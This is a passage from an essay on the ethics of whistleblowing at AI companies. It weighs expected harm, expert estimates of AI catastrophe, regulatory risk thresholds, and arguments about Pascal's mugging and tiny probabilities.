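| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 45% | 55% | −820 |

Moving from 60% to 45% turns a gain of 1,640 lives into a loss of 820. Changing the number of people at risk could not turn a gain into a loss; doubling the world's population, for example, would only double every figure in the table. So the verdict depends more on the direction of the effect than on the size of the stakes.

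The stakes matter when the insider compares her expected gain with the ordinary harms of breaking a confidence, such as a broken promise and the loss of her colleagues' jobs. An expected gain of 1,640 lives easily outweighs those harms, while a gain of a thousandth of a life might not. But people who warn about AI often focus mostly on how terrible a catastrophe would be, which doesn't establish whether an insider should disclose. If anything, very high stakes make it more important for her to be right about whether disclosure would lower the risk or raise it.

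The example also assumes that the disclosure would do as much harm if it backfired as good if it worked. If it would instead raise the risk by two in a million if it backfired, a disclosure with a 60% chance of helping has an expected loss of 1,640 lives, and the insider would have to be more than two-thirds confident that it would help. She would need the same confidence if the two effects were equal but she considered causing a death twice as bad as failing to prevent one.

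The whistleblower can affect these odds by choosing what she discloses and to whom. If she privately tells a regulator about a skipped test, there is little for a rival to copy or a terrorist to use. Posting a folder of internal documents online is riskier, because any page she misjudges could help one of them.

### Whether future generations count

So far the calculation has included only people alive today. A war that killed 99% of humanity would leave 82 million people to rebuild. Killing them too would raise the death toll by only about 1%, but it would also prevent every later generation from existing. For that reason, the philosopher Derek Parfit thought that killing the last 1% would be far worse than killing the first 99%. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth, more than a million for each person now alive.

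With that figure, reducing the risk by one in a million saves an expected 10 billion lives instead of 8,200. A disclosure with a 60% chance of helping has an expected gain of 2 billion lives, and one with a 45% chance has an expected loss of 1 billion. The results are far larger, but whether each disclosure produces an expected gain or loss does not change.

Counting future generations changes how a disclosure's expected effect compares with other considerations. If only people alive today count, a disclosure with a 50.1% chance of lowering the risk saves about 16 lives in expectation, which an insider could sensibly weigh against the harm to her colleagues. If future generations count in full, it saves 20 million, which no promise could outweigh. But if the chance is 49.9%, the expected loss is 20 million lives. Nobody can predict the effects of publicity to within a tenth of a percentage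 point, and the insider knows less about these effects than about anything else in the decision. Counting future generations makes the answer depend on them even more.

It is also unclear whether the serious-harm test can count people who would never exist because of extinction. Almost everyone agrees that future people matter in some ways. For example, it would be wrong to bury nuclear waste that will leak and poison a town in 300 years, even though none of the victims has been born. But those victims will exist when the waste leaks, whereas extinction would leave nobody to be harmed later. On Feinberg's account, harm sets back someone's interests, and people who never exist have no interests to set back. A world without them would still plausibly be much worse, which supports a general argument for preventing extinction. But this doesn't show that anyone beyond the present population would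 suffer the harm to others that De George's test requires.

Bostrom's number is also easy to doubt because he assumes that humanity survives every other danger. If those dangers add up to a 1% chance of extinction each century, and 10 billion people are born per century, humanity could expect roughly 100 more centuries and a trillion more people. A reduction of one in a million would then be worth about a million future lives, which is a lot but only a ten-thousandth of the earlier figure.

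Häggström thinks longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, has a lot going for it, but he has come to see it as "an impractical detour" in arguments about AI, since an AI that wiped out humanity would kill everyone now living. His point seems to hold for an insider too. If 82 million expected deaths don't persuade someone that a risk is serious, a number with 16 zeros that counts future generations probably won't either. Future generations also add much less to the case against a catastrophe that humanity would survive, such as an engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people.

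### If someone else would have spoken

The marginal effect also depends on what would have happened without the disclosure. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a colleague would have revealed the same facts at about the same time. Only 30% of the effect is then due to the insider, so the 8,200 lives saved fall to 2,460, the 1,640 in the case with a 40% chance of backfiring fall to 492, and the expected loss of 820 falls to 246. If the colleague would have spoken later, the insider gains some time, which may matter a great deal just before a dangerous release and very little if the next release is a year away.

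This reasoning can go badly wrong when everyone follows it. Suppose ten engineers know about the skipped test and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. Any one of them can calculate that at least one of the other nine will report it with 61% probability, and may conclude that reporting it herself isn't worth losing her job. But the chance that all ten stay silent is already 35%, and it rises as more of them reason this way. They would do better to ask what the group should do and, if they trust each other enough, to agree on who will report it.

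The opposite problem arises when a disclosure would do more harm than good. If each of the ten engineers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them goes public. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It gives an insider some reason to hesitate when equally well-informed colleagues have thought about disclosure and decided against it. How much she should hesitate depends on their reasons. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* noted in 2024 that many employees and outside evaluators of AI companies had signed non-disclosure agreements. If colleagues stay silent because they fear a lawsuit, their silence is not evidence about whether a disclosure would help.

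### Who bears the risk

A common objection to expected harm is that it adds up deaths regardless of whose they are. Suppose a thousand mountaineers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on a climb. The expected harm is one death. It is also one death if a factory secretly exposes a thousand neighbours to the same risk to save money. Most people would think the factory's behaviour is much worse. The neighbours, unlike the mountaineers, did not agree to the risk and get no enjoyment from it, and the formula leaves out both differences.

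AI has some of the same imbalance. Experts in MIT's survey judged that users and the general public are the most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governments are the most responsible for dealing with them. MIT notes that this is normal in risky industries. Airline passengers, for example, don't design the planes. But in those industries, binding standards and liability give the responsible parties a reason to protect everyone else, and MIT finds that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

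The objection shows that expected harm is not all that matters, but it doesn't show that expected harm is a bad measure of how much harm a risk threatens. An insider can use expected harm to argue that a risk is serious, and then give the lack of consent as a further reason for disclosure. Counting each death without consent as, say, two deaths would combine the two, but it is hard to see how anyone would choose the number. For extinction in particular, who bears the risk matters less than usual, because the company's executives would die along with everyone else. But they stand to gain far more than most people if things go well, which may make them too willing to take the chance.

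The same objection applies to the insider. If her disclosure has a 40% chance of making a catastrophe more likely, she too is exposing 8.2 billion people to a risk without asking them. She can reply that she is trying to reduce the danger and to give people a say in a risk that the company has hidden. This reply is weak if she publishes the details of a dangerous capability, because most people could do nothing with them while a few could do great harm.

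## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and what risks society accepts

The 1% chance of extinction in the examples so far was only an illustration. People who study AI give figures ranging from well under 1% to 70%, so "low-probability" may be the wrong description. Whether it fits depends partly on the event and the deadline. Someone who gives a 10% chance might mean that AI will kill everyone within ten years, or that it will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. It also depends on what counts as low, since a 5% chance of rain is low but the same chance of a dam bursting is alarming.

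### What experts and forecasters estimate

The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026 the institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. It asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. That would be over 800 million people, though still far short of extinction. The experts gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates were:

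| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters thought faster AI progress was more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

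A forecaster's overall estimate should fall somewhere between the two rows, depending on how likely she thinks rapid progress is. The 23% figure for rapid progress in the panel's early results should not be used to combine the rows, because it is a prediction of what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress had happened, not the probability of rapid progress. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows that the institute corrected its description after readers noticed the difference.

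Smaller AI disasters are too likely to be called "low-probability". The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. Fifty deaths is nearly twice the 27 that the US regulator counted in its investigation of the Ford Pinto, so a disaster of this size would surely be "serious and considerable". An insider with evidence that her company was on course to cause one could meet even a strict version of De George's first condition. The forecasts alone are not such evidence, because they cover the whole industry.

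*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a similar result from MIT's expert survey. The experts judged every risk on their list, including false information, more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, so "catastrophic" can hardly mean extinction here.

Older surveys asked about extinction more directly. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because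 a minority gave very large figures. The median in AI Impacts' 2022 survey was also 5%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon.

Estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is asked. When AI Impacts asked other researchers in 2023 how likely the same outcome was to result from humans being unable to control AI, the median doubled to 10%. This makes little sense, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5%, presumably because people who attend such events are already worried.

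Forecasters with good records have tended to give lower probabilities than AI experts. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports the median forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction, while AI experts gave 12% and 3%. "Catastrophe" again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' 12% was slightly higher than the 10% that the 2026 experts gave even assuming rapid progress, but the panels were different, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

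More discussion has not closed the gap between people who are concerned about AI and those who are sceptical of the risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 concerned people and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for two months of structured debate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

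### Insiders' own figures

Current and former employees of AI companies often give much higher figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Tom's Hardware reported his estimate in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

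*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports two higher estimates of the probability of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70% within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

These insiders know things about AI systems that outsiders don't. But the probability of extinction also depends on what governments and rival companies do, and engineers have no special knowledge of that. The insiders whose estimates reach the press are also probably more worried than their colleagues, because someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% has little reason to speak to a journalist.

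Some leaders of AI companies give similar figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. An Anthropic employee who announced an estimate of 15% would therefore add nothing to what Amodei has already said.

Common Dreams quotes Hubinger as saying that "the risk from present models is low", so his 10% estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. De George's serious-harm test is about the harm that a company's product or policy will do. An insider who agreed with Hubinger would therefore have to argue that her company's policy of building more powerful models threatened extinction, rather than the model now on sale. She would need evidence about that policy, such as a plan to go ahead without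 adequate safeguards.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, points out that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Extinction from AI has no past cases to count and no theory to calculate from, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. We can trust a forecaster's judgement if she has often been right about similar questions, but this doesn't work for very rare events, because a forecaster who says 1% and one who says one in a million will both look right as long as nothing happens.

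People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. In 2023 the institute that ran the forecasting tournament asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some familiar unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000. The format of the question probably affects experts too, though perhaps less.

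Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue instead that speculation about extinction distracts people from problems AI already causes, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. This objection is about priorities, so it would apply even if the 5% median were correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that nobody can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 5% risk, but reassuring estimates are subject to the same difficulty. A company that releases a powerful model is judging that the chance of disaster is small enough, even if nobody writes a number down. If that judgement has no better basis than Hubinger's, rejecting his estimate does not make the release safe.

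Forecasters' records also provide a little evidence that their risk estimates are too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. Experts think faster progress means more danger, so underestimating progress would make their risk estimates too low. This evidence is fairly weak, since someone could misjudge a mathematics test and still be right about extinction.

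The estimates are more useful for rough comparison than for precise calculation. Both 1% and 10% are far above a limit of one in a million, so the difference between them doesn't matter when deciding whether the risk exceeds that limit. A risk of one in a billion would fall below it, and surveys cannot rule that out. They show, however, that many informed people who have thought about the question, including sceptics, are not confident that the risk is anywhere near that small.

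### Risks that regulators and scientists have tolerated

Engineers and regulators in other fields have had to decide what chance of disaster to accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for a chance of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt, of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If the roughly 95 reactors now running only just met this goal, there would be a roughly even chance of at least one such accident by 2100. The commission can tolerate this because core damage usually does not kill anyone. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and the radiation caused no detectable deaths. The guideline is ten times stricter for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can leave.

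Dam safety rules tie the acceptable chance of a failure to the number of people it would kill. Under the US Army Corps of Engineers' guideline, the yearly chance of a failure that kills ten or more people should be below 1 in 10,000. For 1,000 or more deaths, it should be below one in a million. Ten times the deaths requires a tenth of the probability, so the expected harm at the limit stays at one death per thousand years. For a catastrophe that killed everyone on Earth, the same rule would allow a chance of about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Nobody should take that figure literally, since the natural risk from asteroids is probably far higher, but it shows how quickly the tolerable probability shrinks as the death toll grows.

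Other limits apply to the risk each person faces. Britain's Health and Safety Executive holds that an industrial activity should not expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

The best-known limit on acceptable extinction risk is the one the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set during the Manhattan Project. He ran the project's Chicago laboratory when the fear arose that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to an interview the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton said he would have stopped work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, but that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later rejected the story and said that ignition was impossible, not just unlikely. The figure may reflect what Compton would have accepted, but it was never an official rule, and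 it is doubtful that anyone calculated such a probability.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, says he could imagine accepting the bomb test because the evidence that the atmosphere would not ignite was overwhelming. He isn't sure what probability would have been too high, but writes that "Likely 1 in 1000 chance of doom is too high." He also wants the benefits of a risky decision to outweigh its downsides by a wide margin, perhaps ten to one, in case the calculations are wrong.

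Saunders cares about the quality of the evidence behind a risk estimate as well as the number. He ranks evidence of safety from mathematical proof, the best, down to "vibes", a general feeling that a system is probably fine. A theory that allows precise estimates comes second. He thinks physicists could have one for a nuclear explosion but that AI developers probably can't. So an AI company's estimate of a three-in-a-million risk would deserve less trust than a physicist's.

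AI companies have described the disasters they want to avoid, but have not said what probability of those disasters they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of 12 companies and found that none stated a limit combining severity with probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse of its models, xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues also note that Anthropic's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor had already built an equally dangerous model without such safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If every company reasoned this way, the total risk could keep growing without anyone taking responsibility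 for it.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very advanced AI would escape human control. Somebody would still have to decide how high a probability to accept.

| Source of the limit | Event | Highest acceptable chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor, per year |
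| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 | Per reactor, per year |
| US Army Corps of Engineers | Dam failure killing 1,000 or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | Per dam, per year |
| Health and Safety Executive | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Per person, per year |
| Compton, as Buck reported | Destruction of life on Earth | About 3 in 1,000,000 | One-off |
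| Saunders | "Doom" | Probably below 1 in 1,000 | One decision |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | None stated | None stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths from misuse | None stated | None stated |

### What a 0.1%, 1% or 10% chance would mean

The limits for reactors and dams are yearly, while most estimates of AI risk cover a decade or a century. If the risk is the same every year, which is a simplification, they convert as follows:

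| Total chance of extinction | Over ten years | From 2027 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 74,000 a year |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 7,400 a year |
| 10% | 1 in 95 a year | 1 in 700 a year |

A 0.1% chance of catastrophe might be tolerable as a risk to each individual, but it would be unacceptable as a chance of mass death. For individuals, it would just about meet the British limit if spread over ten years, and would be well within the limit if spread out to 2100. But even spread out to 2100, it is more than 13 times what the Army Corps allows for a dam failure that kills 1,000 people. As a one-off risk, it is over 300 times Compton's limit, and Saunders thought a 0.1% chance was probably too high.

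If the chance of extinction by 2100 is 1%, the yearly chance is slightly higher than the nuclear commission's target for core damage at a single reactor. If the 1% chance is over ten years instead, each person's yearly risk is ten times the British limit. Some people would still accept a 1% risk for AI's benefits. Scott Aaronson, for example, puts his "Faust parameter", the highest risk he would accept, at 2%. But safety regulators don't normally let an industry impose such a risk on the public.

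A 10% chance exceeds every numerical limit in the table, whether over the next decade or the rest of the century. Over a decade, it would average about 1 in 95 a year. Roughly 1 person in 130 worldwide dies each year from all causes, so if Hubinger is right, AI will be a bigger threat to a typical person over the next ten years than everything else combined.

These figures are for AI as a whole, whereas the limits for reactors and dams apply to a single site. If ten companies contributed equally to a 0.1% risk, each would be responsible for about 0.01%. That is still over 30 times Compton's limit, but an insider would need some reason to think her employer's share was that large.

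By the standards of safety engineering, then, none of the three estimates is low. In ordinary speech, 0.1% and 1% are clearly low, and even a 10% chance falls short of the "likely danger" in De George's textbook. An insider who accepts the median expert's forecast can't honestly say that her company will cause a catastrophe, but she may be able to say that it is taking a risk that a dam owner would never get permission to take.

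## Whether a tiny chance of extinction can justify a breach

An insider who multiplies the size of a catastrophe by its probability can take an unlikely disaster seriously, but she may no longer be able to dismiss any risk, however small. Suppose that breaking a confidence does as much harm as one death. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, a disclosure is worth making if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8.2 billion. If the 10^16 people who could still live on Earth also count, the threshold falls to 1 in 10 quadrillion.

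If a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction were enough to justify a breach, almost any leak would pass the serious-harm test, because nobody can rule out effects that small. An accountant at an AI company might leak the payroll because the embarrassment could slow hiring and delay the next model by a day, which could give a safety researcher time to notice a fatal flaw. People use the test to separate the few secrets worth revealing from the many that aren't, and it can't do that if almost every leak passes.

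### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money the next day. Pascal refuses. He thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will bring back ten times the amount, but a much smaller chance that he will bring back 2,000 times the amount. Pascal's refusal is sensible, because a larger promise need not have a higher expected value if it is also less believable.

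The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any number of extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the man would keep any promise he made, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Since this probability no longer depends on the size of the promise, the mugger can raise his offer until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

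Most people think he should have kept it, but it is hard to say where he went wrong. He could have lowered his probability that the mugger would deliver each time the mugger raised the offer. To be safe, he would have had to lower it at least as fast as the offer grew, however large the offer became, and it is not clear what evidence could justify that.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) replaces the magic in the original Pascal's mugging with research on human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells one of Pascal's descendants that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says that the brewery that makes a certain ale also develops vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal should buy him a pint. An insider could get a similar email from someone who says that humanity will survive only if she posts her company's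 source code online. If she cares only about expected harm, she can't delete the message just because it is almost certainly nonsense.

### Why some philosophers accept fanaticism

Pascal's reasoning commits him to fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines this roughly as the view that for any sure benefit and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite benefit so great that the tiny chance of it is better than the sure benefit. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit has to accept this view. Wilkinson admits that he finds it intuitively wrong to let someone die for a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating a vast number of happy lives, but he defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

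The clearest argument that a tiny chance of extinction might justify a breach comes from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). In the paper's example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten times as many years but 0.1% less likely to work. She accepts, and he makes the same kind of offer again and again.

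| Swaps made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each swap looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them she will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond:

- **Recklessness:** the last ticket really is better than the original. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
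- **Timidity:** at some point she should refuse a swap, even though it barely lowers her chances and the devil could make the prize as large as he liked.
- **Non-transitivity:** each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity hard to believe, and they are reluctant to give up transitivity. The paradox also works for harms. A 99.9% chance of ten deaths seems worse than one certain death, and a 99.8% chance of 100 deaths seems worse still. Continuing in this way leads to the conclusion that a minute chance of an unimaginable number of deaths is the worst prospect of all. The natural way to resist this conclusion is to say that extra deaths matter less and less as the toll rises, so that there is a limit to how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such limits.

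The paradox proves only a limited amount about an insider, because the devil can keep multiplying the payoff indefinitely, but the number of lives she could save is limited. If each swap multiplies the number of lives by ten, ten swaps take her from one life to more than the world's present population, and the chance of success is still 99%. To get down to roughly a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone, she would have to accept much worse swaps, such as 33 that each double the number of lives and cut the probability by a third. Many people would refuse the first of these, which trades one certain rescue for a two-thirds chance of saving two people. So the paradox doesn't force her to value a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction at 8,200 lives, unless she also counts an enormous number of future people.

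Another of Wilkinson's arguments is about scale. Suppose someone says that no benefit at odds of one in a million, however large, is better than saving 100 lives for certain. She might still say that a large enough benefit at those odds is better than saving one life for certain. But if we multiply both options by 100, the sure option saves 100 lives, and she has to say that the gamble is no longer better, although only the scale has changed. If she instead says that no benefit at those odds is better than saving one life for certain, and would say the same about any sure benefit, then a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world is no better than curing a headache for certain. There must then be a point between one in a million and certainty where a tiny drop in probability matters more than any difference in what is at stake.

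If value had an upper limit, the good a rescue does would also depend, oddly, on how close the world already is to that limit, and so on events that nobody can now affect. Wilkinson points out that which of two options is better today could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

He also doubts that we should put much trust in intuitions about small probabilities. In experiments, many people treated a 1% risk of permanent harm from an operation as no worse than no risk, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a good reason not to dismiss a one-in-a-million chance just because it feels like zero. The argument is less convincing when applied to the mugging, because people who have done the arithmetic still think Pascal should keep his wallet.

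Accepting fanaticism also causes problems. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite benefit beats any sure benefit, the same tiny chance of an infinite benefit must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas call the result "infinity obsession". An insider who reasoned this way would have to care more about how a breach affected anyone's odds of eternal life than about whether it made AI safer.

### Ignoring small probabilities

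The obvious way for Pascal to keep his wallet is to ignore probabilities that are small enough. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended it recently. Monton thinks people ought to ignore tiny probabilities, while Smith thinks only that they are allowed to. A reader who commented on Petra Kosonen's interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* supports the idea with an example from childhood. The reader used to believe that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. If it had been wrong to ignore small chances, the reader might have put a lot of effort into not moving.

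Smith argues that any practical rule must allow a margin of error, because people can't calculate probabilities exactly. Since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may therefore also ignore those with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too, and so would the next one, until we could ignore everything. But similar reasoning would "prove" that a man with a full head of hair is bald, by removing one hair at a time, so the reply shows only that the boundary is vague and not that there isn't one.

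Monton argues that the appeal to average results fails for long shots, because people live only once and can't repeat the gamble often enough to expect a win. Wilkinson thinks this may be right about a person's own life, but replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, adds that the gambles have to be sufficiently independent. Attempts to prevent extinction from AI are all bets on the same event, so Wilkinson's reply is weaker for insiders than for, say, people who fund risky medical research.

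Even if we should ignore some probabilities, it is hard to say which. Kosonen reports cut-offs from Monton and from two eighteenth-century French thinkers, Buffon and Condorcet:

| | Cut-off | Reason for choosing it | A total risk of 1% | A disclosure that lowers the risk by 1 in a million | The mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
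| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Difference in that daily risk between men of 47 and 37 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Chance of about 50 tails in a row | Counts | Counts | Ignored |

All three cut-offs protect Pascal from the mugger, and none of them lets anyone ignore a 1% chance of extinction. But Buffon's is about 200 billion times Monton's, and the probability in the insider's case falls between the two. Monton thinks people can reasonably choose different cut-offs. That may be acceptable when someone is deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket, but it is less satisfactory when she is deciding whether to break a promise to others, because she could choose whichever cut-off gave her the answer she wanted.

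Any sharp cut-off also gives strange results for probabilities close to it. Beckstead and Thomas show that on one such view, a chance just below the cut-off of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that people who ignore small probabilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. An insider who used Buffon's cut-off would see no difference between a disclosure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 20,000 and one that lowers it by one in a trillion.

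### Slicing a risk until it disappears

Kosonen raises the more serious problem that any risk consists of smaller ones. If the chance of extinction from AI by the end of 2100 is 1%, the chance of it on any particular day is about 1 in 2.7 million. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore that, and someone who ignored each day's risk would ignore the whole 1%. Monton's cut-off is much lower, but the risk in any particular tenth of a millisecond would still fall below it.

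Kosonen is surely right that nobody should ignore a large risk on these grounds, but it is hard to explain why a century is the correct unit and an hour isn't. Häggström's warning against judging one release at a time applies here too, and a company could divide a release further, by feature or by month of use.

Tail discounting, a version of the proposal that Beckstead and Thomas set out, avoids the problem. It ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, so cutting an outcome into slices doesn't change its place in the ranking. Kosonen argues that extinction would probably not be at either end, because there is a real chance of worse futures, such as ones full of suffering, and of better ones. If so, even a slight reduction in the chance of extinction counts, including the insider's one in a million. But another version ranks the differences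 an act could make instead of the outcomes. It would probably ignore her disclosure, because preventing extinction is an extreme and very unlikely difference.

These repairs have their own difficulties. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or to preferences that go round in a circle. An example of Kosonen's about charities shows how a circle can arise, and it is easy to adapt to an insider. Suppose she compares her options two at a time and, unrealistically, ignores any difference in risk of less than two percentage points:

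| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Colleagues who lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 5% | 0 |
| Tell a regulator | 4% | 1 |
| Go public | 3% | 2 |

Going public is better than silence, because a drop of two points counts and easily outweighs two jobs. Silence is better than telling the regulator, because losing a job counts and a drop of one point doesn't. Telling the regulator is better than going public, because it saves a job and the remaining difference is only one point, which again doesn't count. So for each of the three options, she prefers one of the others.

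### The total risk and one insider's effect on it

People who worry about AI often reply that the risk of extinction is nothing like Pascal's mugging, because many experts put it at 1% or more. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks governments should ignore the risk. It doesn't help an insider much, because she can't remove the whole risk. If the total is 1% and her disclosure would lower it by one in a million, there are three possibilities:

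| What would happen | Probability | What her disclosure does |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe, whether or not she speaks | 0.9999% | Breaks a promise without preventing anything |
| A catastrophe only if she stays silent | 0.0001% | Saves everyone |
| No catastrophe, whether or not she speaks | 99% | Breaks a promise without preventing anything |

If the insider may ignore the possibility in the middle row, her only remaining reasons to speak are ones that don't depend on preventing a catastrophe. Kosonen calls this the "No Difference Argument" and considers it the strongest of three arguments for ignoring extinction risks, although she rejects all three. In her example, a donor gives $10,000 to AI safety. She assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe within a century is 0.1% and that $1 billion would reduce that chance by a hundredth. The donor then lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 billion,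 a ten-thousandth of the insider's effect.

One in a million is still 10 billion times the probability Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise. The insider can also explain how her disclosure might work. A regulator could read about a skipped safety test and order the company to run it, and the company could then discover a dangerous flaw. Every step is familiar from other industries, whereas the mugger's promise of happy days from another dimension has no precedent.

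This difference also offers a way to reject the payroll leak without any cut-off. The accountant can imagine the leak preventing extinction, but he can just as easily imagine it causing extinction by delaying his company and letting a more careless one take the lead. Pascal could likewise imagine a second stranger who rewards people for keeping their wallets. When someone has no evidence that an act is more likely to help than to backfire, the tiny chances on each side roughly cancel out. Even someone who thinks that no probability is too small to matter can therefore ask an insider for such evidence.

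### Seat belts, vaccines and votes

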